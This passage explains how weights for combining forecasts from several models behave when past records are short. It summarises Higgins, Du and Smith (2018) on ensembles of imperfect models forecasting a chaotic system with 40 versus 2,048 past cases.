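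Javeed and colleagues give an example in which the forecasts converge to a single distribution as the data grow, but the weights on the parameters never converge to a limit among the allowed values. The mixture is then well defined, but the choice of its most heavily weighted member would not be stable.

### When past forecasts are few

All these methods need data to set the weights. Suppose a coin is fair and two models put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. The best weights are one half each, but with only 40 tosses, stacking gives one of the models a weight of exactly zero in 27 per cent of samples. A seasonal weather forecaster with 40 years of records has about as much evidence for each season.

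Higgins, Du and Smith (2018) argue in *On the Design and use of Ensembles of Multi-model Simulations for Forecasting* that when every model is wrong, a single probability forecast from several models is likely to mislead. They simulated a chaotic system from a simple equation and forecast it with four imperfect versions of that equation. They used either 40 or 2,048 past cases to set the weights and other details of the forecasts, and repeated this for 512 different sets of each size.

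The weights hardly varied with 2,048 cases, but with 40 they varied enormously, and useful models often got no weight. A single lucky forecast from a poor model or bad forecast from a good one could change them. The individual models' forecasts also scored worse than with the long record, typically by between half a bit and two bits. A loss of one bit means giving the actual outcome half the probability. Some long-range forecasts did worse than a forecast of the system's average behaviour, which requires no model.

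This is a good reason to distrust the exact probabilities, but a weaker reason to switch to a single model. The combined forecast usually beat the best single model when both had only 40 past cases, and its advantage was greatest when the short record made the best model hard to identify. Its advantage was smaller against a single model tuned on the long record, especially at longer range. Higgins and colleagues add that the comparison isn't quite fair, because four models use four times as much computing as one, and the best model might win if it could use all of that computing for extra simulations.

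They doubt that any statistical method can make up for such a short record. They mainly suggest studying individual simulations to find out how long each model can stay close to what actually happened and which physical process makes it fail. A forecaster can use that knowledge to improve the models without waiting decades for more data.
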